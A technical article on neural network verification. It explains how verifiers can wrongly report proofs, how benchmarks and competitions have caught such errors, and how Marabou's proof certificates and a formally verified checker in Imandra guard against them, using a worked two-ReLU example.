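# Verified checkers for certifying properties of neural networks

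## Why a network verifier needs a second, smaller program to check it

Neural network verification means trying to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some region, not only the tested ones. A verifier is a program that searches for such a proof, or for an input that breaks the requirement. Verifiers can now handle some image classifiers with many millions of parameters, but they are large pieces of software with ordinary bugs, and a bug can make a verifier report that it has proved something false. A verified checker is a much smaller program that guards against this. Its developers prove it correct using software that inspects every step of their proof. The checker then either checks evidence from the verifier or computes a guarantee of its own.

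### Networks and queries

Most of this work concerns feed-forward ReLU networks, which pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer applies an affine map, z = Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of biases. It then applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to every entry, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer usually has no ReLU. The whole network would be a single affine map without the ReLUs, which make it a function of flat pieces that bends wherever some ReLU switches between passing its input through and returning zero.

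A very small network is enough to show the methods at work:

N(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The first layer has weights 1 and −1, the second adds the two results, and all biases are zero. The network computes the absolute value of x, so its largest output on this interval is 1. Suppose that somebody wants a proof that the output y always stays below 1.5. A verifier receives this claim as a query, which lists the input region, the equations of the network and the *negation* of the requirement:

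```
−1 ≤ x ≤ 1
u = x,   v = −x
p = max(0, u),   q = max(0, v)
y = p + q
y ≥ 1.5
```

The query describes a violation of the claim. If some x satisfies every line, the query is satisfiable (SAT) and that x is a counterexample. If no x does, the query is unsatisfiable (UNSAT) and the claim holds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) give the same convention for the field's annual competition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

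The requirement researchers test most often is local robustness. A network that correctly puts an input x₀ in class c is locally robust at x₀ if it also puts every input within a small distance ε of x₀ in class c. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) write this as a margin f_c(x) − f_i(x) that must be positive for every other class i and every x in the region, where f_i(x) is the network's score for class i. They measure distance by the largest change to any single coordinate, so for an image, an ε of 1/255 lets every colour value of every pixel move up or down independently by one brightness level. The matching query is whether that region contains an image on which some other class scores at least as high as c.

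### Two answers that differ in how easy they are to check

Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network once on the input the verifier returned. Suppose the claim about N had been y < 0.9, which is false, and a verifier returned x = −0.95. Running N on this input gives p = 0, q = 0.95 and y = 0.95, so the claim fails. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the input or whether its code has mistakes, though rounding can leave the result in doubt when y is very close to the limit.

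An UNSAT answer comes with no counterexample that can be checked by running the network. For the true claim y < 1.5, running N on a thousand points and seeing no output above 1 is encouraging, but it proves nothing about the points in between. A proof has to cover the whole interval. Tracking ranges shows that p and q each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because it ignores the fact that p and q are never both positive. Splitting on the sign of x gives a tight enough bound. If x ≥ 0, then q = 0 and y = x ≤ 1. If x ≤ 0, then p = 0 and y = −x ≤ 1. These cases cover the whole interval, and y stays below 1.5 in both, so the query is UNSAT.

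Most leading verifiers use branch and bound. They compute bounds and, where these are too loose, split the problem and try again. Each ReLU has two modes, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ combinations. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test set, issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. They are small, yet each has 300 neurons. Good bounds rule out most combinations in bulk, but in general, no known method avoids exponential growth in their number. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark in which Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester translates random 3-SAT logical formulas into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, so that a violating input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Verification is therefore at least as hard as 3-SAT, for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm. When a formula has no solution, nobody knows whether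 there is always a short proof of that.

A verifier that answers UNSAT reports the result of a long computation that the user did not see. The answer is useful if the verifier is sound, meaning that whatever it reports as proved is true. A sound verifier may run out of time on a true claim, but it must not overlook a case and still report the claim as proved.

### How often verifiers get it wrong

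Testing for lost cases is difficult because nobody knows the right answer on hard instances. Zhou and colleagues therefore built networks with known flaws. They generated random inputs, chose for each a nearby point close to the edge of the permitted region, and trained the network to misclassify that point while classifying the rest of the region correctly. The planted point also had to be hard to find, because verifiers usually begin with an adversarial attack, a quick search that changes the input step by step towards a wrong classification. If the attack succeeds, the verifier returns SAT without running its proof machinery. The training therefore kept the network's error at the planted point small and taught the network to resist the several hundred most recent attacks on each input. Afterwards the team discarded every planted point that a much stronger set of attacks could find. In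 the two models where they measured the distance, the remaining points were on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly.

The result was 26 models in nine architectures, with 206 planted counterexamples that no attack had found. An answer of UNSAT is certainly wrong on each of those instances. The counts below follow from the percentages Zhou and colleagues give for each model.

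| Verifier | Version or setting | False UNSAT answers | Instances supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | splits on ReLUs and other activations | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN | splits on the input region | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT | splits on activations | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT | splits on the input region | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou | 2023 competition version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou | 2024 competition version | 0 | 186 |
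| PyRAT | default | 0 | 186 |

These fractions are small, and the errors were confined to a few kinds of network. No tool gave a false UNSAT on fully connected or plain convolutional ReLU networks. The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT all occurred on networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and outputs the average of each patch. Both tools compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which was written as if the window always moved by exactly its own width, and which gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. The library's developers corrected it once they had the test cases. Marabou's errors occurred on one network that used the tanh function in place of ReLU and on vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but the exact cause remains unknown.

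A common way to gain confidence in a verifier is to compare its answers with those of another, but this can fail when the two share code. Here two verifiers from different research groups agreed on false answers because they had borrowed from the same library. The clean records also deserve some suspicion, because PyRAT and the 2024 Marabou proved nothing on the average-pooling and tanh networks, even on instances with no planted flaw, and so had little opportunity to err there.

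Zhou and colleagues also deliberately introduced bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to test whether the benchmark would detect them. One bug shrinks the region and the intermediate bounds before verification. On the example network, shrinking the interval by a fifth leaves −0.8 to 0.8, where the output never exceeds 0.8, so a verifier with this bug would report a proof of the false claim y < 0.9. Another bug makes the verifier discard a random share of its subproblems. On the four small convolutional models they used, the benchmark detected the shrinking only once it reached somewhere between 26% and 50%, and the discarding only at 38% to 45%. They offer these figures as evidence that the benchmark works, but a verifier that discarded a third of its subproblems would have passed the test on those models.

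### The competition record

The VNN-COMP competition has run every year since 2020. It awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. The organisers rarely know the correct answers in advance, so when two tools disagree, they accept a reported violation only if the tool's counterexample works. This rule is sensible because a counterexample is the one thing they can check, but it also means that an UNSAT answer counts as correct if nobody refutes it.

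For the 2023 competition, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark of small vision transformers, having removed the instances that an attack could break or a simple bounding method could prove. No participant found a counterexample in the remaining instances, and Marabou reported a proof for every one. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound. Zhou and colleagues, citing the organisers' report, attribute this to the way Marabou used an external solver. When they ran the same version on their own vision transformers, it answered UNSAT, meaning that no counterexample exists, on 19 of the 20 instances where they had planted one.

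The 2025 competition included a version of the planted-counterexample benchmark with 50 instances, all of them SAT. α,β-CROWN found violations in all 50. NeuralSAT found violations in 30 and answered UNSAT on 12 others. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, found none and answered UNSAT on 18. The main scoring accepted counterexamples only if they broke the specification exactly, and it awarded points for the 30 false UNSAT answers, so one team could earn points for SAT and another for UNSAT on the same instance. An alternative scoring, with a tolerance of one millionth, penalized the false answers, and CORA's total on the benchmark fell from 180 points to −2,700. This sensitivity to the tolerance suggests that the violations were extremely slight and that some of the false answers may owe more to rounding than to faulty logic, though they would still mislead anyone relying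 on them.

In a second case from that year, the verifier NNV placed first on a benchmark of 200 image-classification instances with credit for 190 proofs, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so at least 19 instances had earned points for both a proof and a counterexample. With the small tolerance, NNV incurred exactly 19 penalties and its score for the benchmark dropped from 100 to 0. NNV's entry included a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the penalties, though Kaulen and colleagues do not say so.

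For 2026 the organisers tightened the rules so that a counterexample must satisfy the input constraints exactly (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A counterexample whose output violates the requirement only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ still scores, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a rival's UNSAT answer, so contradictory answers can both earn points in borderline cases. On that year's planted-counterexample benchmark of 60 instances, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN one. These counts are harder to interpret than the 2025 figures because the penalty column mixes false UNSAT answers with missing or invalid counterexamples. A newcomer called Agate received 955 penalties across the competition. Its author attributes the poor result partly to a late bug in the code that writes out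 counterexamples, which would not produce false proofs.

On the vision transformer benchmark, a verifier called ACT received credit for proving all 200 instances, compared with 123 for the next best, α,β-CROWN. No verifier found a counterexample. ACT may be better on these networks, and its developers include a check that compares computed bounds with sampled runs of the network. But the published results don't establish whether all its proofs are correct. The benchmark's proposers warn that it may fail to reveal unsound verifiers because they removed most instances with known counterexamples.

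Other entries show how little the answer alone conveys. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and searches around the extremes, and its author describes its UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2026 it got full marks on a benchmark of aircraft-taxiing controllers, the same score as tools that had bounded every input. Vibecheck came second overall. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. It had no penalties in the regular track, a better record than the winner's. But if an AI system can write a verifier in two months, there may be no person who knows all of its code. This makes it more valuable to have a reason to believe the verifier's answers that doesn't depend on someone knowing the code. Both competition reports include a longer-term goal for verifiers to supply proofs for UNSAT.

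### Shrinking what has to be trusted

Proving the verifier itself correct would be the direct remedy, but researchers have mostly regarded this as infeasible for the leading tools. α,β-CROWN, for example, propagates bounds on graphics cards through the PyTorch and CUDA libraries, tunes those bounds by gradient ascent, splits problems, adds cutting planes, and hands some smaller networks to Gurobi. A proof would need an exact mathematical description of each of these parts, including how the hardware rounds. Gurobi's source code is not public, so researchers could not write that description for Gurobi even with more effort. The team also keeps changing the tool. In 2025 it added a new technique for discarding parts of subproblems, and a change of that sort would require revising the proof.

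Checking a finished argument is much easier than finding one. Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean and Isabelle/HOL already rely on this. People use this software to write definitions, statements and proofs, and it checks the proofs mechanically. Its automation helps them find proofs, and may be intricate and buggy. But every finished proof must pass through the kernel, a small part of the program that implements only the basic rules of inference. If a bug in the automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it, so a false theorem can get through only if the kernel also has a bug.

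The trusted base of a conclusion is everything that must be correct for it to hold. For a theorem about a neural network, this includes the kernel, the hardware, any axioms that the proof assumes, and often a compiler and a parser, which turns a file into a network and a query. Ladner and colleagues note that version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's language for queries, had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own and the tools came to accept slightly different dialects. Two verifiers could then, in principle, interpret the same file as different queries. Version 2.0, new in 2026, has a formal grammar. The trusted base also includes the formal definitions. If the definition of average pooling contained the same false assumption about window movement as auto_LiRPA did, every proof built on it would pass the check but be about the wrong network.

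Three designs follow from the wish to keep this base small. They differ mainly in where the computation happens.

One approach is to leave the search to an ordinary, untrusted verifier and have it write a certificate, which is data that lets a separate checker confirm the answer without repeating the search. For the example network, the certificate would record the split at x = 0 and, for each half, the multipliers (a Farkas vector) that combine the constraints into an impossibility such as 1 ≥ 1.5. If the checker is formally verified, meaning that its code has a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification, a bug in the verifier can lead to a rejected certificate but not to a false guarantee. Zhou and colleagues object that proof production works only for verifiers that somebody has adapted to it, while a benchmark can test any verifier. This is true, but a checker examines every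 answer a user means to rely on, while a benchmark catches a bug only where somebody has planted a counterexample.

Another design, known as proof by reflection, needs no outside verifier. Developers write a decision procedure inside the proof assistant, prove once that a "yes" answer implies the claim, and then run the procedure there on each network. For the example, this would produce a theorem that N(x) < 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1, and the trusted base would include little beyond the proof assistant. The drawback is that all the arithmetic has to run in the proof assistant, which is designed for checking proofs rather than multiplying large matrices.

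The remaining design also starts from a proved program, but compiles it and runs it outside the prover. Such a program is called a certifier because it computes the guarantee itself, without needing a certificate. It can run much faster, but the compiler must also be trusted. A certifier that has been proved correct can still fail to certify true claims. If it only tracked ranges, it would compute an upper bound of 2 for the example network and would have to refuse the claim y < 1.5, although the claim is true.

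## How a certificate shows that no bad input exists

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, showed how a verifier can back an UNSAT answer with a certificate, and built the method into Marabou. They knew of no earlier network verifier that did this. As in the hand proof for the example network, a certificate splits the problem into pieces and gives a short list of multipliers for each piece.

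### The query as equations and bounds

Marabou writes every query in one standard form. It collects all the quantities in the network, from the inputs to the outputs, in a long vector **x**, and asks whether some **x** satisfies

A**x** = 0, l ≤ **x** ≤ u, and f = ReLU(b) for every ReLU in the network.

Each row of the matrix A is a linear equation. The vectors l and u give every variable a lower and an upper bound, and these bounds encode the input region and the violation. For each ReLU, b is the input and f is the output. A bias is a constant, so it becomes an extra variable whose two bounds are equal.

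Every ReLU also has an auxiliary variable, aux, and A includes the equation f − b − aux = 0. The variable measures how far the ReLU raises its input. If b is positive or zero, the ReLU is active, so f equals b and aux is zero. If b is negative, the ReLU is inactive, so f is zero and aux equals −b. Bounds alone can therefore express either phase: b ≥ 0 and aux ≤ 0 for active, and b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0 for inactive. The auxiliary variables, described in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), keep A the same throughout the proof. The 2022 version of the method instead added a new equation, f = b, whenever it assumed that a ReLU was active.

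In the example network, x enters one ReLU and −x enters the other. Write h₁ and h₂ for their outputs (p and q in the earlier query). The equations are

```
E1:  h1 − x − aux1 = 0
E2:  h2 + x − aux2 = 0
E3:  h1 + h2 − y  = 0
```

and the bounds are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 1.5 ≤ y ≤ 2, with h₁, h₂, aux₁ and aux₂ all between 0 and 1. The bound y ≥ 1.5 is the violation. The upper bounds on the other variables follow from the interval for x. For instance, aux₂ is ReLU(−x) + x, which is the same as ReLU(x) and so cannot exceed 1.

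### How a single vector rules out a box

Leave the ReLU constraints aside for a moment. The bounds describe a box, and the linear part of the query asks whether the box contains a point where all the equations hold. To show that it doesn't, choose a multiplier for each equation, multiply, and add up the results. The multipliers form a vector w, and the sum is a single expression,

wᵀA**x** = c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ.

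Its largest possible value over the box is easy to compute. Take the upper bound of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound of each variable with a negative one:

M = (sum of cⱼuⱼ over all cⱼ > 0) + (sum of cⱼlⱼ over all cⱼ < 0).

If M is negative, the linear constraints have no solution. Suppose they had a solution **s**. Then A**s** = 0, so wᵀA**s** = 0. Since **s** lies in the box, cⱼsⱼ is at most cⱼuⱼ where cⱼ is positive, and at most cⱼlⱼ where cⱼ is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. Adding these bounds gives 0 ≤ M, which contradicts M < 0.

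This is the easy half of Farkas' lemma, a classical result on systems of linear inequalities. In the version that Isac and colleagues proved, either the linear constraints have a solution or some w makes M negative, but not both. The harder half is that such a w exists whenever there is no solution. It guarantees that when the verifier finds that a box is empty, there is a vector to put in the certificate. A checker does not need the harder half. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues used only the easy half to prove a checker for these certificates correct.

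No w works for the example as it stands, because its linear constraints have a solution. One solution is x = 0, h₁ = h₂ = aux₁ = aux₂ = 0.75 and y = 1.5, which satisfies all three equations and keeps every value within its bounds. The network cannot produce these values, since ReLU(0) is 0, not 0.75, but the linear constraints allow them, so a proof must also use the ReLU constraints.

### Splits and the proof tree

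Marabou can handle a ReLU constraint by splitting the query into two subqueries, one for each phase. It runs the linear solver on each subquery and splits on another ReLU if the linear constraints still have a solution. The certificate records this search as a proof tree. The root represents the whole query, each inner node records which ReLU Marabou split on, and each leaf contains a vector w for the bounds in force there. If the bounds directly contradict each other, as when a split sets f ≤ 0 but the query requires f ≥ 0.25, a leaf in the 2022 format can identify the variable instead of giving a vector.

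For the example, one split on h₁ is enough.

| Leaf | Bounds from the split | w | Combined expression | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ inactive | x ≤ 0, h₁ ≤ 0 | (0, 0, 1) | h₁ + h₂ − y | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| h₁ active | x ≥ 0, aux₁ ≤ 0 | (−1, −1, 1) | aux₁ + aux₂ − y | 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

In the inactive leaf, w selects only E3. Since h₁ = 0, the output y equals h₂, which is at most 1, so y cannot reach 1.5. In the active leaf, w subtracts E1 and E2 from E3. The terms in x, h₁ and h₂ cancel, leaving aux₁ + aux₂ − y. The total is negative in both leaves, so neither has a solution.

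If neither leaf has a solution, the whole query is UNSAT. To see why, take any solution of the full query, including its ReLU constraints, and let b be the input to the ReLU. If b is at most zero, then f = 0, so the solution also satisfies the bounds of the inactive branch. If b is at least zero, then f = b and aux = 0, so it satisfies the bounds of the active branch. Any solution at a node is therefore also a solution at one of its children. In a tree of any depth, a solution at the root would then be a solution at some leaf, so if no leaf has a solution, the root has none either.

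The proof for the active leaf depends on the bound aux₂ ≤ 1. The two 2025 papers on Marabou's certificates initially set the upper bound of an auxiliary variable to the upper bound of f minus the lower bound of b, which here is 1 − (−1) = 2. The same w then gives 0 + 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the checker must reject w. No other vector would work, because x = 0.5, h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 1, aux₁ = 0, aux₂ = 1.5 and y = 1.5 would satisfy every linear constraint in the leaf. The claim about the network is still true, but to prove it with the weaker bound, the verifier must also split on h₂ or tighten a bound.

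### Where the vectors come from

Marabou gets most of w as a by-product of solving. Its linear solver uses the Simplex algorithm, which rewrites the equations by adding multiples of some to others. It stops when it finds a point within all the bounds, or when it reaches an equation that cannot hold within them. Every equation it produces is a combination of the original rows, so Marabou only has to record the multipliers. In the active leaf, for instance, Simplex could reach y = aux₁ + aux₂, where the right side is at most 1 and the left side is at least 1.5. The multipliers that produce this equation are −1, −1 and 1.

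Solvers also tighten bounds during a run, and each new bound may depend on several earlier ones. A run can include many thousands of these steps, many of them irrelevant to the final contradiction, and storing a separate proof for each would take a lot of memory. Isac and colleagues avoid this by keeping two vectors for each variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Each vector records how to derive the bound directly from the solver's initial bounds. When the solver tightens a bound using an equation, Marabou adds up the vectors of the bounds involved, each multiplied by its variable's coefficient, and then adds the equation's multipliers. If a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, subtracting the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's gives a suitable w.

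The paper's example shows how a chain of solver steps reduces to one equation. The inputs are x₁, between 2 and 3, and x₂, between −1 and 1. The network computes b₁ = x₁ − x₂, f₁ = ReLU(b₁) and b₂ = −2f₁, and b₂ then enters a second ReLU. In the branch where both ReLUs are active, the solver derives b₁ ≥ 1, then f₁ ≥ 1, then b₂ ≤ −2. This contradicts b₂ ≥ 0, which holds because the second ReLU is active. The certificate needs only the last vector, which combines the equations into −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0. The left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so the equation cannot hold, and a checker can confirm this without the solver's bounds on b₁ and f₁.

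### Bound-tightening lemmas

Some bounds follow from a ReLU constraint but not from any combination of the linear equations. If f = ReLU(b) and f is at most 5, for example, then b is at most 5 too, because a ReLU never lowers its input. Marabou stores such a step as a lemma. The lemma consists of the bound it starts from, a vector that proves this bound, the new bound, and the name of the rule that leads from one to the other. The 2022 method has five rules for ReLUs:

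| Known bound | New bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| f ≥ k, where k > 0 | b ≥ k | A positive output equals its input |
| b ≥ k, where k > 0 | f ≥ k | A positive input passes through unchanged |
| f ≤ k | b ≤ k | The input never exceeds the output |
| b ≤ 0 | f ≤ 0 | The output is zero when the input is not positive |
| b ≤ k, where k > 0 | f ≤ k | The output is either b or 0, and both are at most k |

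The active leaf with the weak bound aux₂ ≤ 2 needs a lemma. In that leaf x ≥ 0, so the input to the second ReLU, −x, is at most zero, and the fourth rule gives h₂ ≤ 0. The vector w = (−1, 0, 1) then gives x + aux₁ + h₂ − y, which is at most 1 + 0 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5.

Lemmas can also make the split unnecessary. At the root, E3 gives h₁ = y − h₂, which is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Since h₁ is positive, the first rule gives x ≥ 0.5. The input to the second ReLU is then at most −0.5, so h₂ ≤ 0 by the fourth rule. With this bound, w = (0, 0, 1) gives at most 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5 at the root, so the proof tree has a single node. The lemma x ≥ 0.5 also rules out the earlier false solution, which had x = 0.

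To check the first of these lemmas, a checker uses the lemma's vector, (0, 0, −1), to turn E3 into −h₁ − h₂ + y = 0. Adding h₁ to both sides gives h₁ = y − h₂, and the checker computes the smallest value of the right-hand side from the current bounds. It then confirms that h₁ and x are the output and input of the same ReLU in the query, and that the step matches one of its built-in rules. Even a correct step fails the check if it uses a rule the checker doesn't have.

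A lemma may rely only on earlier lemmas. Otherwise, two false bounds could be used to prove each other. The 2025 work on proof minimization therefore numbers the lemmas in the order that the verifier found them. A lemma learned inside one branch can be used only in that branch and the branches below it, because it may depend on the phase that the branch assumes. In the example, the lemma h₂ ≤ 0 from the active leaf would be false in the inactive leaf, where x may be −1 and h₂ may be 1.

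Desmartin, Isac and colleagues found in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) that lemmas account for most of a certificate and most of the checking work. Their early checker could save time by accepting lemmas unchecked, but then a certificate no longer guarantees its claim. For example, an invented lemma that h₂ ≤ 0 at the root would "prove" the false claim y < 0.9 in the inactive leaf, where h₁ is already zero. Adding a matching lemma for h₁ would "prove" the claim on the whole interval.

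### What the checker has to compute

The checker walks through the tree from the root. At each inner node, it confirms that the two children are the two phases of a ReLU in the query, updates the bounds for each child, and checks any lemmas. At a leaf, it computes wᵀA and then M, and accepts the leaf if M is negative. It never runs Simplex, decides where to split, or uses the heuristics that make a verifier fast and complicated.

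To compute M, the 2023 checker goes through the coefficients one by one. It multiplies each negative coefficient by its variable's lower bound and every other coefficient by its variable's upper bound, then adds up the products. Isac and colleagues point out that checking needs no division, which makes it numerically more stable. Avoiding division also makes exact checking straightforward. Computers store a network's weights as binary fractions, and adding or multiplying binary fractions gives another binary fraction, so a program that doesn't limit the number of digits can store every result exactly. Division can give results that have no finite binary form, such as 1/3.

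Marabou's own checker doesn't take advantage of this. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that the checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. If the exact value of M is zero or very slightly positive, rounding could make the computed value negative, and the checker would accept a vector that proves nothing. The soundness argument above assumes that the computed value of M is never too low.

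The checker also assumes that the bounds at the root are right. Suppose a bug in the verifier recorded 0.8 instead of 1 as the upper bound of both h₂ and aux₂, and someone wanted to prove the false claim y < 0.9. With the violation y ≥ 0.9, the two vectors in the proof tree would give 0 + 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 in each leaf, and the checker would accept them. The arithmetic would be correct, but the wrong bounds would exclude the real violation at x = 0.95, where aux₂ is 0.95. A checker can guard against this by starting from the original query and deriving the bounds on the inner variables itself. The certificates don't help with this step, because Marabou simplifies the query and computes initial bounds before it starts recording a proof. PICID, a newer verifier built on Marabou, has the same gap, and *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) leaves proofs for this preprocessing to future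 work.

### When rounding spoils a certificate

The verifier also uses floating-point arithmetic, so the vectors it writes may be slightly wrong. Often this does no harm. Suppose that the active leaf of the example contained w = (−1, −0.9999, 1) instead of (−1, −1, 1). The terms in x and h₂ no longer cancel completely, and the combined expression becomes

0.0001x + 0.0001h₂ + aux₁ + 0.9999aux₂ − y.

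Its largest value is 0.0001 + 0.0001 + 0 + 0.9999 − 1.5 = −0.4999, which is still negative. The box also limits the leftover terms. A textbook Farkas certificate is less tolerant of small errors. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses a form that lists a multiplier for every inequality, including the bounds, and requires the variables to cancel exactly. Marabou's format omits the multipliers for the bounds because a checker can read them off the coefficients of wᵀA. Small errors in w therefore change the total slightly without making the certificate invalid in form.

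Rounding can make a certificate fail when the margin is small. For the claim y < 1.00005, which is also true, the exact vector gives 1 − 1.00005 = −0.00005 and passes, but the rounded vector gives 1.0001 − 1.00005 = +0.00005. A sound checker has to reject the rounded vector, even though a vector that differs only in the fourth decimal place would prove the claim.

An error in w cannot make a sound checker accept a false claim. If a leaf contains a real violation, every equation holds at that point, so wᵀA**x** is zero there for any w, and its maximum over the box is at least zero. For the false claim y < 0.9, the violating point x = 0.95 lies in the active leaf, and (−1, −1, 1) gives a maximum of 0 + 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. No other vector can bring the maximum below zero. The test is therefore equally reliable however the verifier found w, even if rounding errors, bugs or random numbers produced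 it.

Isac and colleagues measured how often certificates fail in practice. They ran their version of Marabou on 45 of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with four properties each, and switched off the features that could not yet produce proofs. Marabou returned UNSAT on 113 of the 180 queries, and the proof trees for these had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, all of them in 16 of the 113 queries. Most of those 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but one had many, which the team attributed to numerical problems in the query. Recording the proofs increased the running time by 5.7% on average.

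The checker may reject a leaf because the verifier's answer is wrong or only because its evidence is faulty. To find out which, the team passed each of the 77 leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver for logic and arithmetic that avoids rounding. cvc5 showed that every leaf was UNSAT, in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's answers were right and only the vectors were faulty. This is a practical way to repair a certificate, since a leaf is far easier to solve than the query it came from. But accepting cvc5's results for those leaves adds a large solver to the trusted base. Isac and colleagues suggest having such a solver produce its own proof, which could replace the faulty vector in the tree.

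PICID tests each vector before writing it down, and if the test fails, it marks the step in the certificate as a "hole", meaning a step without a proof. A user who needs a guarantee has to treat a certificate with a hole as incomplete until another tool proves the missing step. PICID writes its certificates in Alethe, an existing format for proofs from logic solvers, so that an independent program, Carcara, can check them with exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID. In the tests, more than 99% of the certificates passed. PICID gave a wrong answer on one query, and the certificate for that query showed which steps could have caused the error.

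## A checker for proof trees, proved correct in Imandra

Marabou's own checker can accept a bad certificate for two reasons. Its floating-point arithmetic may round M, the largest value that a leaf's combined expression can take, from just above zero to just below it. Its C++ code, which nobody has proved correct, may also contain a mistake, such as tightening the wrong bound after a split. Exact arithmetic fixes only the rounding, so to fix both problems Desmartin and colleagues rewrote the checker in Imandra, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. They proved that the new checker never accepts a certificate for a query that has a solution.

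The team had a working prototype of the checker in 2023, but had proved little about it beyond some basic facts of linear algebra. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac et al., 2024) still left the soundness of the whole checker open. The version they published in 2025 has the full proof.

### One language for running and proving

Imandra programs are written in a subset of the functional language OCaml, and Imandra proves theorems about the programs themselves. Programmers often instead prove theorems about a model of the program, written in another language. If the model and the program differ, the program can have a bug even though the theorem is true of the model. Imandra's real numbers are also exact, with as many digits as a result needs, so the checker computes M without rounding error.

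Imandra also automates much of the proving. A user states a theorem and may name lemmas that should help. Imandra then looks for a suitable induction, simplifies the goal and applies facts it has already proved. Desmartin and colleagues found this ideal for building a verified checker, though they call the evidence anecdotal and expect the work could be repeated in Isabelle/HOL, Lean or Rocq. They are not neutral, since the company behind Imandra employs one of them and sponsored Desmartin's doctorate.

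Anyone who relies on the checker still has to trust Imandra's prover, the code that reads Marabou's certificate file, and whatever runs the program. For speed, the 2023 prototype used a tool that converts Imandra code into plain OCaml. Running the checker that way means also trusting that tool and the OCaml compiler.

### From the root to the leaves

The checker receives the matrix A, the bounds u and l, a list C of ReLU constraints, and a proof tree T. It identifies each ReLU by the positions of its input variable b, output variable f and auxiliary variable aux. Imandra's type system rules out a tree with a missing branch, but not a vector that proves nothing or a split on a ReLU that isn't in the query, so a recursive function called check_tree tests for these two errors.

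The tree for the example network has two leaves and one split, on the ReLU with the variables (x, h₁, aux₁). At the root, check_tree looks for this triple in C and rejects the tree if it isn't there. Without this check, a certificate for the false claim y < 0.9 could split on a made-up ReLU with input x, output h₂ and auxiliary variable aux₂. Its inactive phase would require x ≤ 0, and its active phase would require aux₂ ≤ 0. The real violation at x = 0.95, where aux₂ is also 0.95, satisfies neither condition, so the split would exclude it.

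If the triple is in C, a function called update_bounds prepares the bounds for the two children:

| Child | New lower bounds | New upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive | f: 0 | b: 0, f: 0 |
| Active | b: 0, aux: 0 | aux: 0 |

The function overwrites the old bounds without comparing them with the new ones. If the parent had x ≥ 0.5, for instance, its active child would have only x ≥ 0. This can make a leaf harder to prove, but it never loses a solution, because the child's box still contains every point of the parent's box that belongs to that phase.

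Marabou can also split on a single variable, with xᵢ ≤ k in one child and xᵢ ≥ k in the other. The checker doesn't need to look up a ReLU for this kind of split, because every number satisfies at least one of the two conditions. Splitting the example this way at x = 0 would not be enough, because only the bounds on x would change, and the false solution with x = 0 and h₁ = h₂ = 0.75 would remain in both children.

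After updating the bounds, check_tree calls itself on both children. It accepts the node only if the split is valid and both subtrees pass. If a check fails, the checker can identify the part of the tree responsible, which shows where in its search Marabou failed to produce a correct proof.

At a leaf, the checker expresses the test M < 0 in terms of polynomials. Each row of A becomes an equation, and each bound becomes an inequality, either uⱼ − xⱼ ≥ 0 or xⱼ − lⱼ ≥ 0. The vector w combines the equations into c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, as before. Where cⱼ is positive, the checker adds cⱼ(uⱼ − xⱼ), and where cⱼ is negative, it adds −cⱼ(xⱼ − lⱼ). In both cases the term in xⱼ cancels, and the constant that remains at the end is M. The two leaves of the example give

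```
inactive: (h1 + h2 − y) + (0 − h1) + (1 − h2) + (y − 1.5) = −0.5
active:   (aux1 + aux2 − y) + (0 − aux1) + (1 − aux2) + (y − 1.5) = −0.5
```

The checker accepts a leaf if all the coefficients are exactly zero and the constant is negative. A program that rounded its arithmetic could not reliably apply this test, because coefficients that should cancel might leave a tiny remainder.

### Why an accepted tree leaves no solution

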